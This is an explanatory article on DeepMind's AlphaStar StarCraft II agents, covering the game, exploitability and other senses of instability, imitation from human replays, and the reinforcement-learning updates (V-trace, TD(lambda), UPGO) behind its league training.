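# AlphaStar's league training and the robustness of its StarCraft II agents

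## StarCraft II, AlphaStar and four meanings of stability

AlphaStar is a program built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, to play the strategy video game StarCraft II. In 2019 it became the first program to reach Grandmaster, the top rank on Battle.net, the game's official online service. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) reports that the final version stood above 99.8% of ranked human players. AlphaStar, a neural network, first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against a growing population of other versions of itself, which DeepMind called the league. Some members of the league existed only to find weaknesses in the others. The resulting agents looked robust by several measures taken inside the league, but human players beat some versions of AlphaStar with fairly simple tactics.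 Whether those two facts conflict depends on what one means by a stable player, and explaining the possible meanings takes some knowledge of the game and a little game theory.

### The game

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game, in which players give orders continuously instead of taking turns. Competitive matches are usually one-on-one. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather two resources, minerals and vespene gas. Players use these to make more workers, buildings, and the soldiers, vehicles and aircraft they call units.

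*StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) is the paper with which DeepMind and the game's maker, Blizzard Entertainment, opened the game to AI researchers. It divides winning into four steps: gathering resources, constructing buildings that produce units, raising an army, and destroying all of the opponent's buildings. The last step is the formal rule for winning, so a player with no army but one building standing has not yet lost. The rule can have odd results because, as Korzekwa (2019) explains in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, one of the game's factions can lift many of its buildings into the air, where units that only attack ground targets can't reach them.

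Each player picks one of three such factions, or races, before the game. Terrans are humans whose varied army includes massed light infantry and tanks that turn into stationary artillery. The Zerg are a swarm of creatures that grow their weapons and ships biologically. Protoss warriors are individually strong and combine advanced technology with psionic powers. Each race has its own units and buildings, so a plan that works for one may be unavailable to another, and most professionals specialise in one race.

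Players can't spend the same resources twice, and much of the game's strategy follows from that. Blizzard's *Game Guide* supplies the vocabulary. A *build order* is the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and trains units. A *rush* is a very early attack. To *expand* is to build a second base for more income, and to *tech* is to spend on the buildings and upgrades that unlock stronger units. *Harassment* means quick raids on the opponent's workers or production, often by a *drop*, in which a transport carries troops past the front line. Players also distinguish *macro*, managing the economy and production, from *micro*, controlling individual units in a fight.

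These choices tend to counter one another. A rush works well against an opponent who has just spent resources on a second base, but it tends to fail against one who built defences early. Heavy defences are wasted if no attack comes, and an opponent who expanded instead will have the larger income.

Neither player can see which of these the other has chosen. A *fog of war* covers everything outside the sight range of a player's own units and buildings. Explored ground stays on the map in grey. Nebu notes in *Game Guide* that players can still see its terrain and known structures, but not troop movements or new buildings. A player's map may therefore be several minutes out of date. Players update it by *scouting*, which usually means sending a unit to look. According to the *Scouting* page of Liquipedia, a player-written wiki, almost any build order requires some scouting in the first three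 to eight minutes.

### Why it is hard for a learning system

DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, listed five obstacles: hidden information, long-term planning, real-time play, the number of possible actions, and the lack of a single best strategy.

The number of actions is the easiest to put a figure on. At each step AlphaStar chooses a type of action out of several hundred, the units that will carry it out, a target, and the moment at which it will next look at the game. Any subset of its units can receive the order, and subsets multiply quickly: fifty units allow 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, different selections. The target can be any point on a grid of 256 by 256. Vinyals and colleagues put the total at roughly 10²⁶ choices per step. (The 2017 research paper gave 10⁸, for a different interface that worked by pointing and clicking on a screen.)

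A ten-minute game contains thousands of such choices, but the program receives the result, a win or a loss, only at the end. An early decision to build the wrong kind of unit may lead to defeat much later, when the armies meet, and the result doesn't show which decision caused it.

Hidden information makes it even harder to counter strategies. Gehring (2018), in *high level strategy selection under partial observability in starcraft brood war*, a study of the game's predecessor, described a good strategy as one that counters both what the opponent is doing now and what they might do next, using only partial observations. A learning system therefore has to have several counters available and work out from limited observations which one applies.

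In 2017 even amateurs could defeat the best StarCraft programs. StarCraft II's built-in opponent follows handwritten rules, and the 2017 paper called its strategies narrow and easy to exploit, although its three hardest settings cheat with extra resources or vision. The paper's own learning agents made no significant progress on the full game.

### Policies, best responses and exploitability

A *policy* is a rule that turns what a player has observed into probabilities for the player's next action. AlphaStar's policy, written π(*a* | *s*, *z*), gives the probability of action *a* given *s* and *z*. Here *s* is everything the agent has observed and done since the game began, and *z* is an optional summary of a human strategy for the agent to follow. *Reinforcement learning* improves a policy by having the program play, receive a numerical reward (for AlphaStar chiefly +1 for a win, 0 for a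 draw and −1 for a loss), and raise the probability of actions that led to more reward than it had predicted. In *self-play*, the policy trains against the current version of itself.

Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, but it can also cycle through strategies without improving. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post, from October 2019, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If the policy currently favours rock, games against itself reward paper, so it shifts to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, so progress looks steady if only consecutive versions are compared, but after three steps the policy is back where it started. Strategies are *non-transitive* when A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C.

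A *best response* is the policy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Against a player who always picks rock, the best response is paper. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players pick each option with probability one third.

*Exploitability* measures how far a fixed policy falls short of that standard: it is the amount a best-responding opponent wins against the policy, minus what that opponent would get if both sides played the equilibrium (the *value* of the game, which is zero here). Let the policy choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, and count a win as +1 and a loss as −1. An opponent who always plays rock beats scissors and loses to paper, and so earns *s* − *p* on average. Always playing paper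 earns *r* − *s*, and always playing scissors earns *p* − *r*. Mixing the three cannot earn more than the best of them, so

exploitability = max(*s* − *p*, *r* − *s*, *p* − *r*).

This is 1, the worst possible value, for a policy that always plays rock. It is ¼ for a policy that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, which an opponent achieves by always playing paper. It is 0 for the equilibrium policy.

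Two consequences matter for AlphaStar. First, a policy can have a high win rate and still be extremely exploitable. In a population where 90% of players always choose rock and 10% always choose scissors, a policy that always plays paper wins 90% of its games and ranks first, but anyone who notices the habit can beat it every time. The equilibrium policy, which nobody can exploit, would only break even there. *Rock, Paper, StarCraft*, by Tavares, Azpúrua and colleagues, studied this tension between playing safely and exploiting weak opponents in the original StarCraft.

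An equilibrium is also relative to a set of strategies. If a training population contains only rock and scissors players, its equilibrium is to always play rock. No member of the population can exploit that policy, but a newcomer who plays paper beats it in every game. The same limit applies to an equilibrium among the members of AlphaStar's league, because the league held only a small fraction of the strategies that StarCraft II permits.

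Nobody can calculate the best response to a StarCraft II agent, as one can to a strategy in rock-paper-scissors. The practical substitute is to train an opponent, or recruit a human one, and count how often it beats the agent. This win rate is a lower bound on how often the best response would win. A successful attack demonstrates a weakness, but a failed one shows only that the attacker did not find one.

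### From the first matches to the Nature paper

DeepMind and Blizzard announced their joint project in November 2016 and released its research tools in August 2017. AlphaStar won all five games of a match against the professional player Dario "TLO" Wünsch on 12 December 2018, and all five against a higher-ranked professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, on 19 December. DeepMind first announced both results on 24 January 2019, in a live broadcast during which MaNa beat a newer prototype. On 10 July 2019 the two companies announced that experimental versions would play anonymously on Battle.net in Europe, against players who had opted in. *Nature* published the full account online on 30 October 2019. The December 2018 agents played one race on one map and could see all visible parts of the map at once. The final agents played all three races, had to move a camera around the map as humans do, and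 worked under tighter limits on how often they could act.

### Four things "unstable" can mean

Someone who calls AlphaStar unstable could have any of four problems in mind, and the answer is different for each.

One is *cycling*, where successive versions beat one another in a circle, like the rock-paper-scissors learner above, and further training brings no lasting gain. Vinyals and colleagues looked for this by computing, at each point in training, the equilibrium mixture over all the frozen copies of agents in the league so far. If training had been cycling, old copies should have kept a substantial share of that mixture. They received little weight, and recent copies dominated. This is good evidence that the run did not cycle among the strategies the league contained.

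*Forgetting* means that an agent can no longer beat an opponent it used to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, this happens whenever an agent switches its choice, because each option beats only one other. Forgetting is easier to avoid in StarCraft II because a player can scout. One policy can contain different replies to a rush and an early expansion, and choose between them after seeing the enemy base. An agent may therefore lose an old skill because its training games no longer include the relevant opponent, and a different choice of opponents can help. The Nature paper measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions. Plain self-play did markedly worse on this measure than training that mixed in past versions, even though the two produced agents of nearly equal rated strength.

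*Exploitability*, in the sense defined above, concerns what a determined opponent can do once training has ended and the policy no longer changes. Such an opponent can search for a flaw and return to it in game after game. AlphaStar's online games were a poor test of this. Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* explained that the program played anonymously because DeepMind wanted opponents to use their usual mix of strategies. It also stated that AlphaStar would not learn from these games, so any flaw a player found would have remained, but few players had reason to look for one. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games do not directly measure how well the agents would withstand repeated attempts to exploit them. A Grandmaster rating earned this way is closer to the paper player's 90% than to a bound on exploitability. The limited direct evidence suggests that the system could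 be exploited. MaNa won the live game of January 2019 by exploiting a flaw in how the prototype managed its units, and in October he told DeepMind that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

Finally, sensible play can *break down in unfamiliar situations*, even when no opponent is targeting a flaw. Korzekwa reviewed games from the summer of 2019 that players had published because they believed they had faced AlphaStar. In some of them, the suspected program trapped itself in its own base with its buildings or kept using a tactic that was plainly failing. The players had identified AlphaStar themselves, and Korzekwa could not tell whether longer training would have removed the errors. On the other hand, AlphaStar's main agents kept improving during training against test opponents that DeepMind had kept out of the league. However, those opponents followed strategies that the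 researchers had picked from human play, such as an early rush with defensive cannons, so they covered only the kinds of surprise that someone had thought of in advance.

Breakdown and exploitability can occur separately. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock is fully exploitable, however often it has faced paper. An agent can also blunder without any action by its opponent, for example by walling itself in. The two occur together when an opponent deliberately steers the game into positions the agent has rarely or never seen, which can take far less skill than beating it at ordinary play.

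## Learning from human replays

AlphaStar's agents first learned StarCraft II from recordings of human games. For each race, DeepMind trained a network to predict what a good human player would do next, and every agent in the league began as a copy of one of these networks. The recordings continued to influence the agents during reinforcement learning, through a penalty and a set of extra rewards. The situations an agent could handle therefore depended partly on which human games DeepMind used and how closely training kept the agent to them.

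### One decision, from observation to order

Suppose a Protoss agent is guarding its base when two enemy soldiers come into view, and a good response would be to attack the nearer one with three of its own fighters. The network's input is a list of units with their type, position, health and other properties, a set of map layers, and overall figures such as the agent's mineral count. It does not include a picture of the screen.

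Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, argues that this list makes the problem much easier than the one DeepMind posed in 2017, when a program had to select a unit by clicking on the right spot. Liu trained a small agent to produce as many workers as possible, once with each interface. Its score rose quickly with the list but stayed flat with clicks, even when training lasted three times as long.

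The units go into a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It compares every unit with every other, so its output for an enemy soldier can reflect whether that soldier is alone or at the head of an army. *Perceiver IO* (2021), which tested a different network in its place, reports that the original transformer handled 512 units and had three layers, which used 128 numbers to describe each unit. The transformer outputs one vector (a list of numbers) per unit, plus an average that summarises them all.

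The map layers, such as terrain height and current visibility, go into a convolutional network, which detects the same local patterns at every point of an image. AlphaStar also copies each unit's vector onto the map at the unit's position, so the network can process the armies together with the terrain. Vinyals and colleagues call this a *scatter connection*. Simpler layers process the overall figures and *z*, the summary of a human strategy.

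All of this then enters an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and learns what information to keep. AlphaStar uses an LSTM because the fog of war hides parts of the map. If a scout saw an enemy building three minutes ago and has since died, the stored information can still affect what the agent does now.

The network then chooses the action one piece at a time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, rebuilt the system at a small scale from DeepMind's published details and describe the sequence. First comes the type of action, here an attack. Next is the delay before the agent looks at the game again, which averages 370 milliseconds but can last several seconds. After a yes-or-no choice about whether the order should queue behind earlier ones, the network picks the units that will carry it out, and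 finally the target, which is either a unit or a point on the map. Each choice becomes an input to the next, so by the time the network selects the three fighters, it has already settled on attacking. Leaving out the queue, the probability of the whole action is a product:

π(*a* | *s*, *z*) = π(type | *s*, *z*) × π(delay | type, *s*, *z*) × π(units | type, delay, *s*, *z*) × π(target | type, delay, units, *s*, *z*).

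AlphaStar chooses each action one part at a time, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word, so it never has to list all 10²⁶ possible actions.

Selecting units needs a special component, because the number of units changes from moment to moment. A *pointer network* scores every unit on the list, picks one, and repeats, taking its earlier picks into account, until it ends the selection. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) first tried a faster method in *TStarBot-X*, a reimplementation of AlphaStar by the Chinese company Tencent. This method made a separate yes-or-no decision for each unit, and the agent often left out a few of the units it was supposed to select.

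Vinyals and colleagues measured how much these components contribute by training networks to imitate humans and testing them against Elite, the game's strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. A basic network won 0% of its games. Adding the chosen delays raised this to 7%, the pointer network to 36%, the transformer to 71%, and the scatter connections to 87%.

The LSTM was not part of that comparison, and a later result casts some doubt on its value for imitation. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) compared versions of an improved network trained with and without the LSTM. The memoryless version was worse at predicting human actions but won 84% of its games against the built-in opponent, compared with 70% for the version with the LSTM. Scripted opponents may give an agent little reason to remember what it scouted, so the result doesn't show that memory is useless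 against people. According to *TacticCraft* (2025), the later StarCraft II agent DI-Star still has the same sequence of encoders, LSTM and action heads.

### Imitating human players

The training set consisted of 971,000 replays from players with a Match Making Rating (MMR), Battle.net's measure of skill, above 3,500. That is the top 22% of players. At each step the network received what the human player could observe and produced probabilities for each part of the next action. Training then reduced the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the human's action and these probabilities. For two probability distributions *p* and *q*, it is

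KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*a*) log [*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)],

where the sum runs over all options *a*. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A replay contains only the one action that the player took, so *p* is 1 for that action and 0 for all others, and the formula shrinks to −log *q*(the human's action). If the human attacked and the network had given attacking a probability of 25%, the loss is about 1.39. At 50% it would be 0.69. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller, so the network gradually assigns more probability to what humans do in each situation.

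Two players in the same position may do different things because they have different plans, and *z* indicates the player's plan. It consists of the first 20 buildings and units in the player's build order and *cumulative statistics*, which record the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that were present at any time in the game. Vinyals and colleagues gave the network the *z* of each replay as an additional input, but set it to zero 10% of the time, so the network learned both to follow a given plan and to play without one.

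They then trained the network further on a much smaller set of 16,000 games won by players above 6,200 MMR. In matches between two Protoss players, this *fine-tuning* raised the win rate against Elite from 87% to 96%.

Mathieu and colleagues found that using only the best games from the start works worse than using all of them. A network trained on all 2.8 million of their recordings (one for each side of a game) beat the built-in opponent 84% of the time. The win rate fell to 65% with only players above 6,000 MMR, about 65,000 recordings, and to 51% with only those players' wins. Training on everything and then fine-tuning on top players' wins gave a win rate of 89%. The ordinary games seem to supply variety that the top players' games lack.

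Frequent actions can also keep a network from learning rarer, important ones. In Han and colleagues' data, many of the recorded steps were waiting or a generic right-click, while some abilities appeared less than once per game on average. When they trained the network on fewer of the common actions and up to ten times more of the rare ones, its win rate against Elite rose from 68% to 85%. Without this change, the network had evidently learned the rare actions poorly. Vinyals and colleagues say little about how they dealt with this problem.

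On Battle.net, the fine-tuned agents earned ratings of 3,947 MMR as Terran, 3,607 as Protoss and 3,544 as Zerg. Their average of 3,699 put them above 84% of human players without any reinforcement learning. DeepMind's main aim at this stage was variety, and the agents could build every unit in the game and played noticeably differently from one game to the next.

Still, 3,699 is about 2,500 points below the ratings of the players whose wins the agents were last trained on, probably because small errors add up. Once an imitator makes a mistake that a top player would not, it reaches a position that is rare in top players' replays, and its next prediction is less reliable. Human opponents later observed a more severe form of this problem when the trained agents broke down in unfamiliar situations.

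Making better use of human replays has not been enough to match the final AlphaStar. Mathieu and colleagues applied *offline* reinforcement learning, which tries to improve on the recorded players without playing any new training games. Their three best agents each won at least 90% of games against an imitation-only AlphaStar that, like theirs, played all three races with one network. The strongest was rated 1,578 on their scale, compared with 1,545 for AlphaStar's fine-tuned imitation agents, which used a separate network for each race, and 2,968 for the final AlphaStar. The final version used several orders of magnitude more computing power, most of it to play against other agents.

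### Why the agents still needed the replays

Vinyals and colleagues did not expect reinforcement learning to work if it started from random play instead of human games. They give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will at first use them clumsily and lose more often, so training makes it less likely to build them. To discover that aircraft can win, the agent would have to construct the right buildings, produce the aircraft and control them skilfully, over thousands of steps in a single game, before receiving any reward for doing so. Random variation in its actions will practically never produce that sequence. DeepMind wrote in October 2019 that without some prior knowledge, even a varied league would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies.

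The same mechanism can destroy skills that an agent already has. An imitation-trained agent can play several strategies, but some are easier to improve than others. According to DeepMind, simple reinforcement learning concentrates on the easy ones, and the agent abandons the rest because they fall behind and start to look worse than they are.

AlphaStar used human data in three ways to prevent this. The simplest was to start each agent with the weights of the supervised policy, so it could already build and use aircraft.

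Alongside the usual update from wins and losses, training continually penalised the KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities and those the supervised policy would give in the same situation. This penalty compares two full distributions, whereas the imitation stage compared a distribution with a single recorded action. The agent can still depart from human habits, but only if doing so wins enough games to outweigh the penalty.

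Finally, DeepMind rewarded the main agents, which it trained to beat every opponent and later entered on Battle.net, for following a particular human plan. During training, the agent received as input a *z* drawn at random from the human data. It also received *pseudo-rewards*, which are separate from the real reward for winning, according to how closely its game matched that *z*. The measure for the build order is *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. If the human built a Pylon, a Gateway, an Assimilator and another Gateway, and the agent built a Pylon and two Gateways, the distance is 1, because inserting an Assimilator makes the sequences equal. The measure for the cumulative statistics is *Hamming distance*, the number of entries in which two lists differ. If the human's game included Stalkers and Oracles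 and the agent's included Stalkers and Phoenixes, the distance is 2, because the entries for Oracles and Phoenixes differ. The order in which things appeared doesn't affect this distance.

Each type of pseudo-reward was active only 25% of the time, so an agent often received a plan as input without being rewarded for following every part of it. In some games the agents trained without *z* and chose their own strategy, as they did on Battle.net. According to Han and colleagues, the league's exploiters, which searched for weaknesses in the other agents, did not use *z*, though some later systems directed their exploiters towards chosen strategies.

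Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to put into *z* took knowledge of StarCraft. They had to decide that openings and army composition are what distinguish one strategy from another. Two games with the same build order and units can still differ in where a player places buildings or when the army attacks, and the cumulative statistics do not capture these differences.

### How much each use of human data added

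Vinyals and colleagues tested these methods by adding them one at a time. They rated the resulting agents on the Elo scale, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. They set the zero point of the scale at the rating of a program that never acts.

| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Built-in opponent, Very Easy | 418 |
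| Built-in opponent, Elite | 603 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the supervised starting point | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and *z* | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data did not reach the level of the game's Very Easy setting. More surprisingly, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation when the replays supplied just the starting point. With the KL penalty keeping the agent close to human play, it added 464. For comparison, 185 points separate Very Easy from Elite. Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning in this experiment thus appeared only with the penalty, which fits DeepMind's account of agents abandoning strategies too early. The ratings don't show this directly, since they measure strength and not the range of strategies an agent retained.

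The experiment was much smaller than the full training run. It used one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and only main agents, which played half their games against current versions and half against past ones. Training stopped after 10¹⁰ steps, which would take a little over two days at the full run's speed of about 50,000 steps per second for each agent. The full run lasted 44 days. An agent starting from scratch might have improved with more time. OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, learned without human games, but *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), a survey of such systems, notes that this took over ten months and huge computing resources. OpenAI Five also had handcrafted rewards and played a simplified version of its game, so its success does not establish whether learning without human games would work in StarCraft II, or how much computing it would need.

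Each row builds on the one before, so *z* added its 140 points with the KL penalty already in place. On its own, *z* might have added more or less.

The experiment also did not test agents against strategies that humans seldom or never use. The test opponents were the 17 agents with hand-picked human strategies that DeepMind had kept out of the league, and 40 early Protoss agents from inside it. All of them came from training that used human replays, so the experiment shows only that human data helps an agent beat opponents whose play derives from human play.

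### Does human data also narrow the agents' play?

In *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, Liu argues that the rewards for following *z* encourage an agent to copy human players instead of looking for new tactics, and that the KL penalty keeps it from moving far from the supervised policy. His evidence comes from the 90 games that the final version played on Battle.net. The Protoss agent opened nearly every game by harassing its opponent with two Adepts and then with Oracles, a type of aircraft. The Zerg agent first built a second base and then attacked with Ravagers in 93.3% of its games.

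These observations could have other explanations. The agents had no *z* to follow in those games, so they repeated the openings they had come to prefer by the end of training. Liu attributes the sameness to the league, which trained each main agent towards a single best response to a mixture of opponents. If he is right, an agent that never learned from human games could have become just as predictable.

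Professional players saw much in AlphaStar's play that was unusual for humans. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer told DeepMind in 2019 that it had "strategies and a style that are entirely its own". DeepMind reported that even the league behind the December 2018 version, which also began with imitation, came to favour building more workers than usual and sacrificing two Oracles to disrupt the enemy's economy. Although training pushed agents towards human play, they could evidently depart from it when doing so won games.

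Human data also does not guarantee variety. Han and colleagues trained a smaller copy of AlphaStar's league on games between Zerg players, using human replays, *z* and the KL penalty. In several repetitions, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league produced only a few types of unit. They suspect that the cause was too little exploration. Their league used far less computing power and only one race, so its results may not fully apply to DeepMind's, but they show that these methods can fail to preserve a wide range of strategies.

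An agent's robustness depends more on the range of opponents it has practised against than on the originality of its own play. Every agent in AlphaStar's league, including the exploiters, started from a supervised policy and was penalised for departing from it. A strategy that barely appears in the replays would be unlikely under that policy, so few agents would try it and the main agents would get little practice at stopping it. Human opponents can use it without any such penalty. This would help explain why simple but uncommon tactics could beat agents that did well against the league.

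That explanation is still a hypothesis. To test it, researchers could train otherwise identical leagues with stronger and weaker KL penalties, then attack the resulting main agents with opponents trained without human replays. If human data narrows the agents' defences, the attackers should do better against agents trained with stronger penalties, which keep them closer to human play. Neither Liu nor Vinyals and colleagues report such an experiment.

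## Learning from wins and losses

An agent had to learn from the results of its own games to become much stronger than the supervised policy it started from. A separate procedure picked its opponents, and the learning algorithm changed the policy so that it beat those opponents more often.

### One reward and a critic

The reward of +1, 0 or −1 arrives only at the end of the game. Many reinforcement learning systems *discount* later rewards, multiplying them by a number slightly below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.999, a win after 1,000 steps would be worth 0.37 at the start of the game, and a win after 2,000 steps only 0.14. Discounting would therefore favor a fast attack that wins 70% of the time over a slow plan that always wins. Vinyals and colleagues used no discount, so a win counts the same whenever it comes.

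The result of a game is a single number, which gives little information about the thousands of decisions that led to it. If training made every action in a won game more likely, it would reinforce the blunders along with the good moves. Blunders turn up more often in lost games, so these errors would average out, but only after a very large number of games.

*Actor-critic* methods reduce this noise by training two things together. The actor is the policy. The critic is a *value function*, V(*s*, *z*), which predicts the final reward from the current situation. Ignoring draws, a value of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning, and a value of −0.6 to a 20% chance. The policy then learns from the difference between what happened and what the critic predicted:

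change in weights ∝ (return − V(*s*, *z*)) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*, *z*).

The *return* is an estimate of the reward that followed action *a*, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the network's weights to make that action more likely. The difference in brackets is the *advantage*. Winning from a position valued at −0.6 changes the policy much more than winning from one valued at 0.9.

AlphaStar learns from short stretches of play, which Liu and colleagues list as 64 steps long, or about 24 seconds at an average of 370 milliseconds per step. Most stretches end long before the game does, so the learning algorithm also uses the critic's estimate at the last step in place of the missing result. If the critic misjudges that position, the error affects what the policy learns.

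### Learning from slightly old games

DeepMind ran 16,000 games at once for each learning agent. The machines that play these games, called *actors*, send stretches of play to a central *learner*, which updates the agent's weights and uses each stretch twice. The actors copy the new weights every ten seconds. Each update uses 512 stretches, or about 33,000 steps, and the learner processes some 50,000 steps per second. It therefore makes roughly 15 updates between copies, so much of its data comes from an out-of-date policy.

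In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) built a large-scale system that separates playing from learning, so the learner doesn't have to wait for the slowest game. Their system processed 250,000 frames per second, over 30 times as many as an earlier method running on a single machine. They also had to correct for the age of the data.

Suppose the old policy attacked 40% of the time in some position and the current policy would attack only 10% of the time. Attacks are then four times as common in the data as they would be in current play. The standard remedy is to weight each step by the *importance ratio*, the action's probability under the current policy π divided by its probability under the old policy μ. For an attack, this is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The correct weight for a sequence of steps is the product of their ratios. These products can become very large or close to zero, so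 a few unusual sequences may dominate an update.

*V-trace*, the method that Espeholt and colleagues proposed, limits the ratios. In the version that worked best in their tests, no ratio can exceed 1:

ρ*ₜ* = min(1, π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*, *z*) / μ(*aₜ* | *sₜ*, *z*)).

Let δ*ₜ* = *rₜ* + V(*sₜ₊₁*, *z*) − V(*sₜ*, *z*) be the critic's surprise at step *t*, where *rₜ* is the reward at that step. V-trace estimates the value of a situation by adding up the surprises that followed, each weighted by the ratios up to that point:

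*vₜ* = V(*sₜ*, *z*) + ρ*ₜ*δ*ₜ* + ρ*ₜ*ρ*ₜ₊₁*δ*ₜ₊₁* + ρ*ₜ*ρ*ₜ₊₁*ρ*ₜ₊₂*δ*ₜ₊₂* + …

The policy update uses *rₜ* + *vₜ₊₁* as its return and multiplies the whole change by ρ*ₜ*. If the old and current policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and the surprises are simply added together. Otherwise the limit on the ratios introduces a bias, because the estimates settle on the value of a policy between the old and current ones.

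Espeholt and colleagues tested the V-trace correction on five tasks in a 3D environment. In one exploration task, agents averaged 229 points with V-trace and 95 with no correction. When half of each batch came from a store of older experience, the scores were 251 and 85. V-trace did best on three of the five tasks with fresh data and on four with the older data mixed in. *Learning Expected Emphatic Traces for Deep RL*, a 2021 paper on related corrections, describes V-trace as very successful where the two policies differ only mildly.

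Even fifteen updates can matter, because StarCraft II offers about 10²⁶ actions per step and many of them are practically equivalent. For example, ordering an army to one point on the map has nearly the same effect as ordering it to the neighbouring point. If the current policy now prefers the neighbouring point, the importance ratio for the recorded order may be close to zero, even though the game would have gone the same way. The correction then almost discards a good example. Vinyals and colleagues say this is why such methods can be inefficient in StarCraft II.

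The limit at 1 worsens the problem over long sequences because ratios above 1 can no longer offset those below it. If the ratios alternate between 0.8 and 1.25, their product over 64 steps is exactly 1 without the limit. With the limit, the product is 0.8³², or about 0.0008, so a surprise at the end of the sequence has almost no effect on the first action.

DeepMind partly solved this by treating the action type, the delay and the remaining arguments as independent and updating each separately. Suppose the ratios for these three parts are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6 at every step. The ratio for the whole action is then 0.51. Over five steps it shrinks to 0.04, while the ratio for the action type alone falls only to 0.77. The network can therefore keep learning when to attack from games in which it would now choose a slightly different target. The parts are not strictly independent, because the network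 chooses the target after choosing the action type.

### Training the critic without corrections

For the critic, Vinyals and colleagues dropped the importance ratios altogether and used an older method, *TD(λ)*. TD stands for temporal difference: the method moves each prediction towards what the next steps revealed. Its target is

*Gₜ* = *rₜ* + (1 − λ) V(*sₜ₊₁*, *z*) + λ *Gₜ₊₁*,

where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the target depends only on the critic's next prediction. That keeps the noise low, but any error in the prediction carries over. At λ = 1, the target is the actual result of the game (or the last prediction, if the stretch ends first), which does not rely on intermediate predictions but varies a great deal from game to game. Values in between mix the two.

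Without ratios, the critic learns how good a position was for the slightly older policies that played the games. The resulting bias is probably small, because a few updates can change which of two neighbouring points the policy prefers without changing its chance of winning very much. The policy update still needs the correction, which Vinyals and colleagues found made learning more stable.

Both ideas are still in use. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, part of an online course on training language models with human feedback, teaches a method that combines importance ratios with a λ-weighted sum of surprises but clips the ratios differently.

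### UPGO: following the game while it goes well

Even with separate updates for the parts of an action, V-trace passes little information back over long sequences. Vinyals and colleagues therefore added a second policy update, the *upgoing policy update* or UPGO. It changes the weights in the direction

ρ*ₜ* (*Gₜ*ᵁ − V(*sₜ*, *z*)) ∇ log π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*, *z*),

where the *upgoing return* *Gₜ*ᵁ is

*rₜ* + *Gₜ₊₁*ᵁ if Q(*sₜ₊₁*, *aₜ₊₁*, *z*) ≥ V(*sₜ₊₁*, *z*), and

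*rₜ* + V(*sₜ₊₁*, *z*) otherwise.

Q is an estimate of the final reward after a particular action. Learning a separate Q for so many actions would be very hard, so AlphaStar estimates it by adding the reward at that step to the critic's value for the next state: Q(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *z*) = *rₜ* + V(*sₜ₊₁*, *z*). The rule compares the Q of the agent's next action with the critic's value for the state in which the agent takes it. If Q is at least as high, the return continues along the game as played. Otherwise, the return stops there and uses the critic's estimate.

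Take the last three decisions of a game that the agent wins. The critic values the three states at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, and there is no reward until the final +1. The value after the game has ended is 0, as in DI-engine, an open-source library with its own UPGO code. The returns are easiest to calculate backwards:

- The third action wins the game, so its return is 1.
- For the second return, the rule checks the third action. Its Q is 1, well above the expected 0.1, so the return continues to the end of the game and is also 1.
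- For the first return, the rule checks the second action. It led to a state worth 0.1 when the critic expected 0.4, so the return stops and takes the critic's value for the second state, 0.4.

The table compares these upgoing returns with the targets that TD(λ) would give for the same game. It also gives what the upgoing returns would have been if the agent had lost at the last step.

| | First state | Second state | Third state |
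|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's value | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| TD(λ) target, λ = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| TD(λ) target, λ = 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.55 | 1 |
| TD(λ) target, λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Upgoing return, win | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Upgoing return, loss | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1 |

After the win, the first action has an advantage of only 0.2 because the victory came after an apparent mistake. That mistake, the second action, has an advantage of 0.6 because the rule depends only on what came after it. The critic may have been wrong about the second action, and the agent did go on to win, so the higher value is less odd than it looks.

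After the loss, the −1 reaches only the third action. Good results can therefore propagate back through a long run of good actions, while bad ones stop early. This should help with plans that work only if every step succeeds, such as building aircraft and then using them well, because the early steps receive credit when the agent carries out the whole plan and wins but aren't penalized when it gets the last step wrong.

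Importance ratios also reduce UPGO's updates less, because it uses only the ratio of the action it is updating, so the return does not shrink with every further step. However, UPGO cannot distinguish between a position that improved because the agent played well and one that improved because its opponent blundered. In principle, it could reinforce a plan that works only because the training opponents respond to it badly.

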